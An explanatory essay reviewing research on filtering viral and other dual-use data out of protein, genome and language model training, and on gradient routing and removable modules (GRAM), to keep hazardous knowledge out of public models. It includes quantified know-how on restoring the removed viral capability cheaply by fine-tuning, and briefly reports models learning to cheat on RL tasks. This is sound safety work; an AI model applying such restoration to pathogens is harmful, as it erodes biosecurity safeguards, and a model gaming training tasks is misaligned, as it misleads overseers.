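A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write using an alphabet of 20 letters. ESM-2, a family of protein language models, is trained to predict hidden letters from the rest of the chain. Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as a text-generating model predicts the next word.

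These models are trained without information about what a protein does. But evolution has discarded most mutations that break a protein, so a mutation that the model rates as improbable is often damaging. Researchers can use these ratings to estimate the effects of mutations before doing an experiment, which could help someone design a vaccine or make a virus more dangerous.

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants) because they wanted to publish the weights without spreading the ability to design human viruses. They kept viruses that infect bacteria in the data. The filter worked as intended. The model's ratings showed no correlation with laboratory measurements on proteins from human viruses,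 and the proteins it generated when attempting to produce them were effectively random. The team also warned that later training for a specific task might get around the filter.

The Evo series is one of only a few biological design tools with any such safeguard, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report by the think tank CSIS.

ESM3-open is another filtered model. EvolutionaryScale trained versions of its ESM3 protein model with up to 98 billion weights, but released the weights of only the smallest, which has 1.4 billion. According to its model card, Hugging Face's *esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins.

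Outsiders could use other versions of ESM3 only through an API. There is no good evidence that EvolutionaryScale intended to pair a filtered public model with a fuller one behind controlled access, though the arrangement looks like that. In the launch announcement, now available as Biohub's *ESM3*, the company promised early access to people whose work could do most to advance science, a criterion based on merit rather than trustworthiness. The API was in public beta by January 2025, according to an update to EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*. The company did not say in the announcement whether the hosted models had been trained on viral proteins.

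Biohub, which now publishes the ESM models, released the weights of its 2026 model, *ESMC 6B*, without the blocks it applies on its free hosted platform. According to the model card, the platform blocks keywords and sequences that match controlled pathogens and toxins.

### Protein models with and without viral data

The most complete experiment appeared in October 2026. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, SecureBio, Oxford and elsewhere, trained models of the ESM-2 design from scratch, with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million or 3 billion weights. They trained each one on about 315 billion tokens, one per amino acid, from a database of nearly 50 million protein sequences.

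Some models trained on all the data, and others trained on one of four filtered versions. Each filter also removes everything that the filters below it in this table remove.

| Filter | What it removes | Share of sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins, and similar proteins from other organisms | 4.77% |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| Tier 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 0.26% |
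| Tier 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |

Maiwald and colleagues tested the models on three tasks. For language modelling, they hid one amino acid at a time and measured the cross-entropy loss in nats (natural-log units). For mutation effects, they compared the models' ratings with laboratory measurements from 217 experiments, 31 of them on viral proteins, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the model puts the mutations in the right order and about 0 if it guesses. For contact prediction, they fitted a simple formula to the model's internal activity to predict which distant parts of the chain touch once the protein has folded.

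The table shows what the tier 1 filter did to performance on viral proteins.

| Model size | Rise in loss (nats) | Change in mutation correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

A rise of 0.173 nats means the filtered model typically gives the correct amino acid about 16% less probability than its unfiltered counterpart does. Tier 0 raised the largest model's loss by 0.26 nats. The precision of contact prediction on viral proteins also fell, by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million weights and 2.8 points at 3 billion.

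Performance on other proteins hardly changed. The loss stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's at every size, and the mutation correlation stayed within 0.009. Contact prediction improved slightly in the two largest models.

The effect grows with model size because the unfiltered models improve faster, as Rathi and Radford also found in text models. Between the smallest and largest models, the mutation correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with the tier 1 filter. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without the filter.

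Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so luck could account for part of the difference between any two sizes, but it is less likely to explain a loss that grows with every increase in size. They also stopped after 150,000 training steps, while the original ESM-2 models trained for 500,000. At 650 million weights, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when training ended, so a longer run would probably have made the filter look more effective.

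### Most of the loss comes from one family of viruses

The effect varies widely among viruses. In the 3-billion-weight model with the tier 1 filter, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, account for about 77.5% of the total rise in viral loss. This is partly due to the choice of test proteins, since retroviruses make up 18% of the viral test sequences but only 3% of the viral sequences that the filter removed. A rough calculation from these figures gives an average rise of about 0.75 nats for retroviral proteins and 0.05 for other viral proteins.

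Mutation prediction follows a similar pattern. The correlation fell by 0.34 on retroviruses, the only family with a statistically clear drop, and by 0.02 on the family that includes influenza.

The unfiltered model predicts retroviral proteins far better than those of any other viral family, so filtering out viral data could reduce performance most on retroviral proteins. The unfiltered model's weakness on the other families also limits what the specialist model can offer. With models like these, losing the viral data would affect an HIV researcher much more than an influenza researcher, who would see little difference.

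The protection is just as uneven. At 650 million weights, the tier 1 filter raised the loss by 0.361 nats on proteins from human viruses that appear on no government control list, but by only 0.070 nats on proteins from listed viruses, which are presumably the ones a developer worries about most.

A narrow filter achieved much of what a broad one did. At the same model size, tier 3 raised the average viral loss by 0.102 nats, and tier 0, which removes 42 times as many sequences, raised it by 0.161. The narrower filters mainly hurt performance on the families they removed and had little effect on other viruses. A developer could therefore define capability profiles finely, perhaps by viral family, and would have less data to add back for each specialist. But the advantage of a broad filter grows with model size.

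### Restoring the missing data for less than $80

Maiwald and colleagues then turned the filtered models into specialists by continuing to train all their weights on the 434,907 viral sequences that tier 1 removes. They counted a model as restored once it matched its unfiltered counterpart of the same size.

Language modelling at 3 billion weights took the most compute, between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). That is 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, which would cost $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The range is wide because the researchers scored this model at only four points, and it reached parity somewhere between the last two.

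To compare this with a second full training run, one can use the standard estimate that training takes six operations per weight per token:

6 × 3 billion × 315 billion ≈ 5.67 × 10²¹ operations, or 5,670 exaFLOPs

Dividing 14 and 24 by 5,670 gives 0.25% and 0.42%. At the same price and chip efficiency, training an unfiltered twin from scratch would cost about $19,000. Restoring the ability to predict mutation effects took even less compute, 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, or roughly $16 to $23.

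The models that needed the most compute had started from the tier 0 filter, which also removes about 1.9 million non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones. The researchers never added those proteins back. Adding back fewer than a fifth of the removed sequences was enough to restore average performance on viruses.

Late training also needed surprisingly little repetition. Viral proteins make up 0.88% of the sequences, so the unfiltered twin probably spent about 2.8 billion of its 315 billion tokens on them. The restored model caught up after 0.8 to 1.3 billion viral tokens, even though *The Finetuner's Fallacy* reports an advantage for early training. One likely reason is that the restored model trained only on viral proteins at the end, so no other data competed with them. If so, the method would restore one field efficiently but damage the model's other knowledge.

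Restoration took a larger share of the pretraining tokens as models grew, from about 0.1% at 150 million weights to about 0.3% at 650 million. The share may then have stopped rising, since the range for 3 billion weights, 0.25% to 0.42%, overlaps with the figure for 650 million. Larger models learned more from each batch of viral data, but the filter had also left them further behind. In language models, by contrast, Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share.

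For much larger models, the cost could be high in dollars, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest it could become a substantial obstacle. But anyone able to build a model of that size could easily afford another 0.4%. These estimates exclude the cost of finding the data, but most relevant protein sequences are public.

### How close the specialist comes to parity

The restored models matched their unfiltered counterparts on viruses but became slightly worse on other sequences. At 650 million weights, the loss on non-viral proteins had risen by 0.011 to 0.026 nats by the time training closed the viral gap of 0.36 to 0.44 nats. That rise was small compared with the viral gap, but larger than the change caused by the filter.

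Rehearsal might prevent some of this. Maiwald and colleagues didn't use it, but adding one non-viral token for every viral one would only double the cost, to at most about $160 for the largest model. It is also unclear how much the higher loss matters in practice, because the 650-million-weight models became slightly better at predicting contacts in non-viral proteins after the same kind of training.

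A restored model can match its twin on average across viral proteins and still do worse on some of them. The researchers checked the restored models against a second set of 45 experiments on viruses. By the end of training, each model fell more than 0.05 below its twin's correlation on at most two of them, but the largest shortfall was 0.136, and a laboratory working on that protein would have a poor specialist.

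Laboratories often train a model further on their own measurements, so a specialist model should be a good starting point for that. Maiwald and colleagues tested this with 3-billion-weight models by fitting LoRA adapters to laboratory data on viral and non-viral proteins. On viral proteins outside the training data, the restored model's correlation was within 0.001 of the unfiltered model's, while the filtered model's was 0.063 lower. This is better evidence of parity than the loss, because it tests a task researchers would actually use the model for.

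The filtered model also improved on viruses when its adapter trained only on non-viral proteins. Its correlation rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its initial gap to the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so a gap of 0.091 remained. Still, training on non-viral proteins can evidently make up for some of the missing viral data, so a vetted user with good measurements may be able to get some of the benefit of a specialist model without having one.

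All of these results come from one model design, which handles viral proteins less well than other protein models do. Some of those models look up related sequences before making a prediction. Filtering may affect these models less, since a user could supply viral sequences during that lookup.

### Evo 2 without an unfiltered twin

Researchers have also tried to restore viral knowledge to Evo 2, but nobody has published an unfiltered version for comparison. The version with 7 billion weights was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. By the formula above, training an unfiltered counterpart would take about 10²³ operations and cost roughly $330,000 at the price and efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assumed. A counterpart to the version with 40 billion weights would cost more than 20 times as much.

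In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the smaller version on a modest collection of genomes from human viruses. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on genomes from viruses that infect bacteria. They measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss and can be read as the number of equally likely letters the model is choosing among. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses blindly has a perplexity of 4.

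On human viruses outside the fine-tuning data, median perplexity fell from 3.83 to 3.55. The control reached 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned copies was not statistically significant with only 12 test genomes. On the genomes used for fine-tuning, perplexity fell much further, to 2.16, so the model seems to have learned a lot about those particular viruses but only a little about viruses in general.

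Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify mutations that help a virus escape antibodies, using a virus that none of the copies had trained on. The score was how often the model ranked a true escape mutation above another mutation, with 0.5 expected by chance. The fine-tuned model scored 0.59, while the original and the control did no better than chance. A tool built for this task scored 0.8.

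This shows that fine-tuning restores some of the missing ability, but not how much. Viral genomes are very diverse, and an unfiltered Evo 2 might have had a perplexity on them of 3.5, which would put the fine-tuned model close to parity, or of 2.5, which would mean it had made little progress. Black and colleagues also had to shorten the sequences that the model processes, which may have weakened it before fine-tuning began.

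*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduces a broader set of tests, BioRiskEval, and applies it to the same model. Fine-tuning on some viruses quickly improved the model's predictions for closely related species left out of the fine-tuning data, but helped much less with more distant relatives. This fits the finding from the protein models that a family's own data matters most, and it suggests that a filter covering only a few named species would be easy to get around.

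They also searched for knowledge that remained despite the filter, using a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts some quantity from a model's internal activity. Without any fine-tuning of the model, the probe predicted the effects of mutations in human viruses with a correlation of 0.159, about as good as ESM-2, which had trained on viral proteins. Evo 2's own ratings had shown almost no correlation with these effects.

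Wei and colleagues conclude that the model may have acquired harmful knowledge despite the filter. But a probe can learn from its own training examples as well as from the model. As a check, they fitted the same kind of probe to a Llama language model that had never specialised in DNA. Evo 2 scored 53% higher, which implies a score of about 0.10 for the Llama model. So perhaps a third of Evo 2's score reflects something it learned from genomes.

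ESM-2 is also a poor substitute for an unfiltered version of Evo 2, because it was trained on proteins instead of DNA and isn't particularly good at viruses. Matching ESM-2 doesn't show that the filter failed, since an unfiltered Evo 2 might have scored much higher. The contact tests on protein models also rely on a formula fitted to internal activity, but they avoid this problem by comparing filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model. In those tests, filtering reduced what the formula could extract about viral proteins, but only by a few percentage points.

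Evo 2 is still not a capable virology model. Wei, Siegel and Henderson caution in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that correlations of around 0.2 are far too low for reliable misuse. Correlations that low also wouldn't help a vaccine researcher much.

Such a researcher may do better with a model built for viruses from the start. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes two, whose training data includes human pathogens. The paper argues that these models pose less risk than Evo because they analyse sequences and do not generate new ones. For a single well-defined task, a narrow tool can be better and cheaper than restoring a general model. A restored genome model would be more useful to a laboratory that needs many different predictions or studies how a virus interacts with its host, since it has already learned the host's biology.

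## Gradient routing and selective gradient masking

With branching, the specialist learns its field only after the base model has finished most of its training. With a removable module, developers can instead train one model on everything from the start, provided they control which weights learn from the hazardous text. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a general method for doing this in *Gradient Routing*.

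### One training step with a mask

In an ordinary training step, the model first processes some text and predicts each next token, which is called the forward pass. The training software calculates the loss, then works backwards through the model to calculate the gradient. The gradient contains one number per weight, which measures how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased. Finally, the software changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

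Gradient routing adds a mask before the last step. For a weight *w* with gradient *g*, the update becomes

new *w* = *w* − *η* · *m* · *g*

where *η* is the learning rate and *m* is the mask, which depends on the label of the text. With *m* = 1 the weight learns as usual, and with *m* = 0 it learns nothing from this text.

In a simple example, a model has six weights, and the developer has set aside the last two for virology. The model trains on a sentence about how a virus enters a cell, with a learning rate of 0.1.

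| Weight | Before | Gradient | Mask | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.30 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.20 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | −0.40 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.46 |

Without the mask, weight 1 would have changed to 0.46, and weights 2 to 4 would have changed too. The forward pass still used all six weights, so the two virology weights can rely on the ordinary English stored in the others. If the developer later sets weights 5 and 6 to zero, none of the changes from training on this sentence remain.

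### The 2024 experiments

Cloud and colleagues first tried the method on images. They trained a small network to compress each handwritten digit into 32 values and redraw it from them, routing digits 0–4 to one half of the values and 5–9 to the other. A decoder that used only the second half could redraw 5–9 but drew almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

In a language model with 303 million weights, researchers routed a single token, "California", to one position in the list of numbers that the layers pass along. After training, the tokens most closely associated with that position surprisingly included "Oregon", "Texas", "Arizona" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had routed none of these.

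The main removal test of gradient routing used a model with 28 million weights and 400,000 children's stories. The aim was to remove what the model learned from stories that mention trees, forests or woodlands, about a fifth of the total. The researchers added 64 neurons to each of five layers and routed the characteristic tokens of these stories to the new neurons. "Tree" got the full mask, while "bird", which is just more common in such stories, got a partial one. After training, they deleted the new neurons and briefly trained the model on 64 ordinary stories to repair it.

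They then repeated the test with some of the tree stories unlabelled, so that the model trained on them as if they were ordinary. With half the labels missing, deletion raised the loss on tree stories by about 0.5, compared with 0.3 for filtering, according to the online essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*. With every story labelled, filtering gave the most lasting removal.

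The method also damaged the rest of the model, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed. In one sample story, the characters "found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy". A generally weaker model also predicts tree stories less well, so this damage probably explains some of the method's apparent advantage over filtering.

In a test closer to real hazards, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 700 million weights and routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology papers and by 1.94 on general web text. They then trained the model for 32 steps on general text and 20 steps on two virology papers. After this training, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above on general text. The virology figure was almost the same, 0.17, when they left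 the 20 routed tokens out of the score.

So routing a few words affected the rest of the subject. But the comparison favours general text, because the general text used for repair was much more varied than two papers. The experiment also had no filtered model as a reference for how large the virology gap should have been.

### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect on unlabelled text to what they call absorption. Suppose the six-weight model trains on another virology sentence, this time without a label, so all six weights can change. Weights 5 and 6 already help predict the sentence, so the loss is lower than it would be without them, and the other four weights have less to learn.

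This can only happen if the virology weights are active when the model processes unlabelled text. In the story experiment, Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, an older method that gives each kind of text its own module and runs only one module at a time. Unlabelled tree stories went through the ordinary module, so it learned about trees too. Deleting the tree module then removed the knowledge only if every tree story had a label.

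The essay on pretraining filtering adds that there must be enough reserved weights to hold the subject, or the model has to store part of it in its other weights.

### Selective gradient masking, step by step

A year later, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced an improved version called selective gradient masking. Before training, the developer reserves a few weights in every layer, some in attention heads and some in MLP units. The developer also sorts the text into three groups, one of which is unlabelled text that the classifier is unsure about.

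| Text | Reserved weights | General weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | Active and learning | Active, but with their gradients set to zero |
| Labelled general | Set to zero, so their activations are zero too | Active and learning |
| Unlabelled | Active and learning | Active and learning |

Training on general text with the reserved weights switched off prepares the model to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets these weights to zero to make the public version, or leaves them in place to make the specialist.

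The 2024 method masked the gradients of activations, which are passed back to earlier layers during training. Blocking them also changed how those layers learned, and hazardous text could still alter some of the general weights. Selective gradient masking calculates the whole gradient normally, then sets it to zero only for the weights that should not change.

This takes extra care in practice because common optimisers also use an average of recent gradients, which can move a weight even when its current gradient is zero. Roland and colleagues, who adopted the idea from Shilov and colleagues, use a separate optimiser for each group of weights.

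### Removing Spanish when labels are missing

Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million weights on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories, in English and in Spanish translation. Spanish stood in for the hazardous subject. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP units in each layer for Spanish, and varied how much of the Spanish text was unlabelled.

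Filtering worked best with perfect labels, but it deteriorated quickly once even a little Spanish got through. Selective gradient masking deteriorated much more slowly, and with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, it removed the language almost as well as a perfect filter did. However, the resulting model's English was weaker, about as good as the filtered model's after 80% of its training.

To measure how much Spanish reached the general weights, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish. They then checked which of these models matched the masked model's loss on Spanish after deletion. In one run, the masked model had trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but did only as well as an ordinary model that had trained on 965,000. The leakage, defined as the ratio of these numbers, was

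965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. For a filter, leakage is always 1, because the model learns normally from every token the filter misses. By this measure, masking with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled leaks no more than a filter that misses about 0.8% of it. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

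These figures may be too optimistic. Deleting weights can make a model assign very low probabilities to certain words, which raises its loss and overstates how much knowledge was removed. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this elsewhere by adjusting the probability of each word after training, but they did not do so in the leakage test, to simplify comparisons between model sizes.

The labelling errors were also fairly mild. The researchers chose the unlabelled stories at random, so they closely resembled the labelled ones. A real classifier might consistently miss one kind of document, such as informal laboratory advice, and the reserved weights might then have learned little that helps predict it. All the missed Spanish also went into the unlabelled group, and none was labelled as general. If a classifier confidently labels a hazardous document as general, the model trains on it with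 the reserved weights switched off, so absorption cannot occur.

### How good the evidence for absorption is

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring the gradients that Spanish and English stories produced in a trained model with no masks applied. They divided the size of each gradient by the size of the weights it would change. Spanish stories produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than English stories did. The relative gradients from Spanish were also larger in the reserved weights than in the general weights.

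However, the general weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, with those from English only slightly larger. This is the weakest part of the evidence, because keeping the subject out of the public model depends on what these weights learn. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients may matter as well as their size, but leave that question for later work.

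Roland and colleagues tested missing labels on more realistic text, using their 800-million-weight models and a related method that puts several modules in one model. With half the labels missing, their method's compute ratio on removed fields was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA adapters. They attribute the improvement to absorption but did not investigate this directly.

That is a clear advantage over filtering, but a ratio of 0.60 is far less impressive than a leakage of 1% or 2%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because a model can predict much of a virology paper from general patterns of English. Roland and colleagues also let some of the labelled text update the shared weights. Still, Spanish has its own vocabulary and made up more than half of the tokens in the story experiment, which probably makes it much easier to isolate than a small scientific field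 written in English. Roland and colleagues' result is the better guide to what a developer could expect with virology.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) present the most sceptical evidence in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They added removable weights to existing models of up to 32 billion weights, the largest use of gradient routing so far, to keep the models from learning to cheat on training tasks. They note that unlabelled cheating could stay out of the remaining weights for reasons other than absorption. In reinforcement learning, a model that already cheats in one way may never try the others. The removable weights may also make an unlabelled example so predictable that every weight changes less, an effect the researchers call inoculation. They use "absorption" more narrowly than Cloud and colleagues do, only for cases where the removable weights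 take a larger share of the change.

Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory tests on small tasks, gradients separated less strongly between the two groups of weights than Shilov and colleagues had reported. But their method did better than training the removable weights first and then freezing them, so inoculation from a fixed set of weights probably isn't the full explanation.

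Selective gradient masking seems to tolerate missing labels better than filtering does, since it did so in several experiments. But without knowing why, a developer can't easily predict how well it would work for a new field, a much larger model or a classifier that misses different material.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, so they contained natural errors, and articles on other subjects could still include biology. The researchers compared the results with those from a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

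They converted the losses into compute by training ordinary models of four sizes. Expressed as compute ratios, the results were:

| Text | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| General subjects | 1.10 | 1.15 | 0.95 |

Masking removed the most biology and preserved more of the neighbouring sciences than the strict filter did. The weak filter removed nearly as much biology and did much less damage to medicine and chemistry than masking did, so which of the two is better depends on what the developer values.

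The filtered models score above 1 on general subjects because they trained on extra general text in place of what the filters removed. But replacing 3.7% of the text can hardly explain a 10% gain, so the conversion is probably accurate only to within several percentage points.

Shilov and colleagues tested whether the biology knowledge was gone by fine-tuning all the weights on an equal mixture of biology and other articles. They counted the steps each model needed to match the biology loss of a model trained on all the data. They also tested a model they had treated with RMU, a post-hoc unlearning method that corrupts a model's internal activity on unwanted text.

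| Model | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The masked model needed 350 steps, seven times as many as the unlearned one but only 3.6% of the 9,689 in the original training. Because it was slightly worse at general subjects from the start, the researchers also compared it with filtered models that they had stopped training early, so that general ability was about equal. In that comparison, it took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered model. But the masked model's loss fell faster at first, which suggests that deletion had removed some of the biology only superficially.

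### What it costs

Shilov and colleagues say in one part of their paper that masking adds 5% to training compute, and in another that it adds 6%. The masked model learns less general knowledge per step, so the developer has to train it longer to compensate. Pretraining both versions would then take about 1.05*C*, compared with 2*C* for separate runs and 1.02*C* for a branch in the earlier example. For a $490 million run, 5% is about $25 million.

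This is only a rough guide, because the penalty was closer to 20% in the bilingual test, where the unwanted subject was most of the text. Nobody has published a figure for a large model. Anthropic, which employs several of these researchers, has not applied even the later multi-module method to any Claude model.

Filtering makes room for more general text in training, and a developer comparing it with masking should take that into account. In the Wikipedia results, the masked model was about 14% behind the weakly filtered one on general subjects, measured in compute.

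### The specialist from the same run

Most of these experiments concern the public version. When Shilov and colleagues tested the Wikipedia model with its reserved weights still in place, its compute ratio on biology was only 0.15, so a biologist would have gained little from access to it.

One likely reason is that there were too few reserved weights to store the information in the biology articles. By a rough count there were only about 4 million, which could store about 17 million bits even at 4 bits each. Wikipedia's biology articles contain about 137 million bits, at Thinking Machines Lab's estimate of one bit per token. The other 250 million weights could not learn from any article labelled as biology.

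The researchers got a much better specialist by loosening these limits. They reserved 256 MLP units per layer instead of 64, and also let biology articles update some of the shared weights, including the token embeddings. With the reserved weights in place, the compute ratio on biology rose to 0.70, while general ability stayed about level with an ordinary model's. Deleting the reserved weights lowered the biology ratio to 0.12, compared with 0.05 for the weak filter.

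A specialist at 0.70 is still well below capability parity. Roland and colleagues' LoRA adapters reached about 0.95 on virology, though with a different model and much less text to learn. Training on the field from the start should help a specialist, but in this experiment the restrictions on which weights could be updated seem to have outweighed that advantage.

The looser settings also carry a risk for the public model, because some weights that remain after deletion were trained on labelled biology. Shilov and colleagues ran their relearning tests only with the stricter settings, so it is unclear whether the settings that produce a useful specialist also produce a public model that resists retraining.

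## One model with a removable module for each hazardous field

A removable module seems to make a useful specialist only if the hazardous text also updates some of the shared weights, but those updates could leave hazardous knowledge in the public version. Roland and colleagues tested this trade-off in the same study that compared LoRA adapters with separate runs. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), trains one model with a removable module for each dual-use field. Most of the team works at AE Studio, a company that did the research with Anthropic.

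### A core and four modules in every layer

GRAM leaves a model's attention layers unchanged and adds small modules beside each MLP layer, one per field. The original MLP layer becomes the core. In the 800-million-weight model, the core has 6,400 units per layer and each module has 640. Each module has 49.2 million weights in total across the model's 24 layers.

The core and the modules all receive the same input, and the layer adds up the outputs of the active ones:

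output = *E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂ · *E*₂(*h*) + *m*₃ · *E*₃(*h*) + *m*₄ · *E*₄(*h*) + *m*₅ · *E*₅(*h*)

Here *h* is the input, *E*₁ is the core, and *E*₂ to *E*₅ are the modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Each *m* is 1 if that module is active and 0 if not. Suppose the core produces 1.8 for one of the numbers in the output and the virology module produces 0.3. The specialist's layer passes on 2.1, and the public version, without the module, passes on 1.8.

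Many large models also divide their layers into parts, called experts, and train a router to choose between them for each token. GRAM has no router. The label on the text determines which module is active during training, and the developer decides after training.

Three settings control the training:

| Setting | What it controls | Stories | 800 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary factor | How often the model trains on a field's text, where 1 is the ordinary rate | 1 | 4 for Lisp, 3 for the rest |
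| Auxiliary spread | The chance that the core also learns from a dual-use batch | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Core robustness | The chance that a random module is active for a general batch | 0.5 | 0.2 |

### A virology batch and a general batch

For a batch of virology papers, the software activates the core and the virology module and leaves the other three modules off. In each layer, the text passes through both active parts, and the layer adds their outputs. After calculating the loss and the gradients, the software always updates the virology module. With a probability of 0.5, it also updates the core, the attention layers and everything else the fields share.

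A batch of ordinary web pages usually trains only the core. One time in five, the software also activates a randomly chosen module, such as the nuclear one, and trains both parts. This trains the core to work with a module attached, so that a specialist doesn't get worse at general tasks.

In Anthropic's simplified description, the general weights freeze whenever the model trains on virology. In the model with 800 million weights, they froze only half the time, and the model trained on virology three times as often as usual. The general weights therefore learned from roughly 60 million tokens of virology, counting repeats, which is more than the 40 million virology tokens in the dataset. Unlike a hazard-filtered model, the public version has trained on the hazardous text, so its protection depends on the virology module having done most of the learning from that text.

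Roland and colleagues varied the settings on the children's stories. Raising the auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 improved the compute ratio on kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also raised the ratio on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. A higher spread therefore gives a better specialist but a less safe public model.

Core robustness works best at intermediate values, where the model scored about 0.93 on general stories with or without a module attached. At 0, it scored 0.98 without a module but only 0.87 with one. At 1, the core had always trained with a module attached, and the model scored only 0.79 without one.

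### Children's stories

For the story models with 26 million weights, GRAM's compute ratios were all within about 0.02 of those from separate filtered runs. They were 0.94 on general stories, 0.95 on kept topics, 0.77 on removed topics and 0.86 on removed topics after fine-tuning.

These averages combine very different topics, as the scores on Roland and colleagues' project page make clear:

| Topic | With its module | Without any module |
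|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Aliens | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Bygone eras | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The module for bygone eras made almost no difference. Filtering had the same problem, since a model that never trained on that topic still had a ratio of 0.90 on it. Stories about the past probably use much the same words and plots as other stories, so there was little separate knowledge to remove.

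Removing the aliens module changed how the model continued a story. Roland and colleagues gave it an opening in which a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside his home before dawn. The model with the module had Samuel find a small glowing alien in the yard, while the model without it had him see tiny robots working in the fields.

They also increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of text from those topics the same. Scores stayed at about 0.88 for general ability and about 0.9 for kept topics. Scores for removed topics rose somewhat but stayed between 0.65 and 0.74, so the method can handle more than a few fields, at least when the fields are as simple as story topics.

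### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The models with 800 million weights gave these compute ratios on real dual-use text, averaged over five profiles (one with no dual-use field and four with one each).

| Method | General text | Kept fields | Removed fields | Removed fields after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered runs | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
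| LoRA adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Unlearning | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

The differences in general ability are within the margin of error, which is about 0.04 or 0.05 for the first three methods. In another analysis, which compared each run of the GRAM and LoRA models with its own baseline, both scored about 1 on general text.

After fine-tuning, GRAM's removed fields recovered to 0.63, compared with 0.58 for filtering. This gap is larger than the margins of error, so the hazardous text that reached the core probably made the knowledge slightly easier to restore. Recovery was still much lower than with unlearning, where it reached 0.91.

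GRAM's lead over filtering on the kept fields may come from a difference in how the researchers trained the models. At this size, the all-data baseline mixed different kinds of text within each update of its weights, while the other models used one kind per update. When Roland and colleagues later switched an ordinary model with 200 million weights to one kind of text per update, its ratio on the dual-use fields fell from 1.00 to 0.76. That could easily account for the filtered models' 0.82. GRAM made up for this by training on the dual-use text three or four times as often.

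The average for removed fields also combines very different scores. With only its virology module active, the GRAM model scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. The averages imply a ratio of about 0.69 on virology once that module is removed. So GRAM removed nearly all of the Lisp capability, but the public version still predicts virology papers about as well as the baseline did two-thirds of the way through its training.

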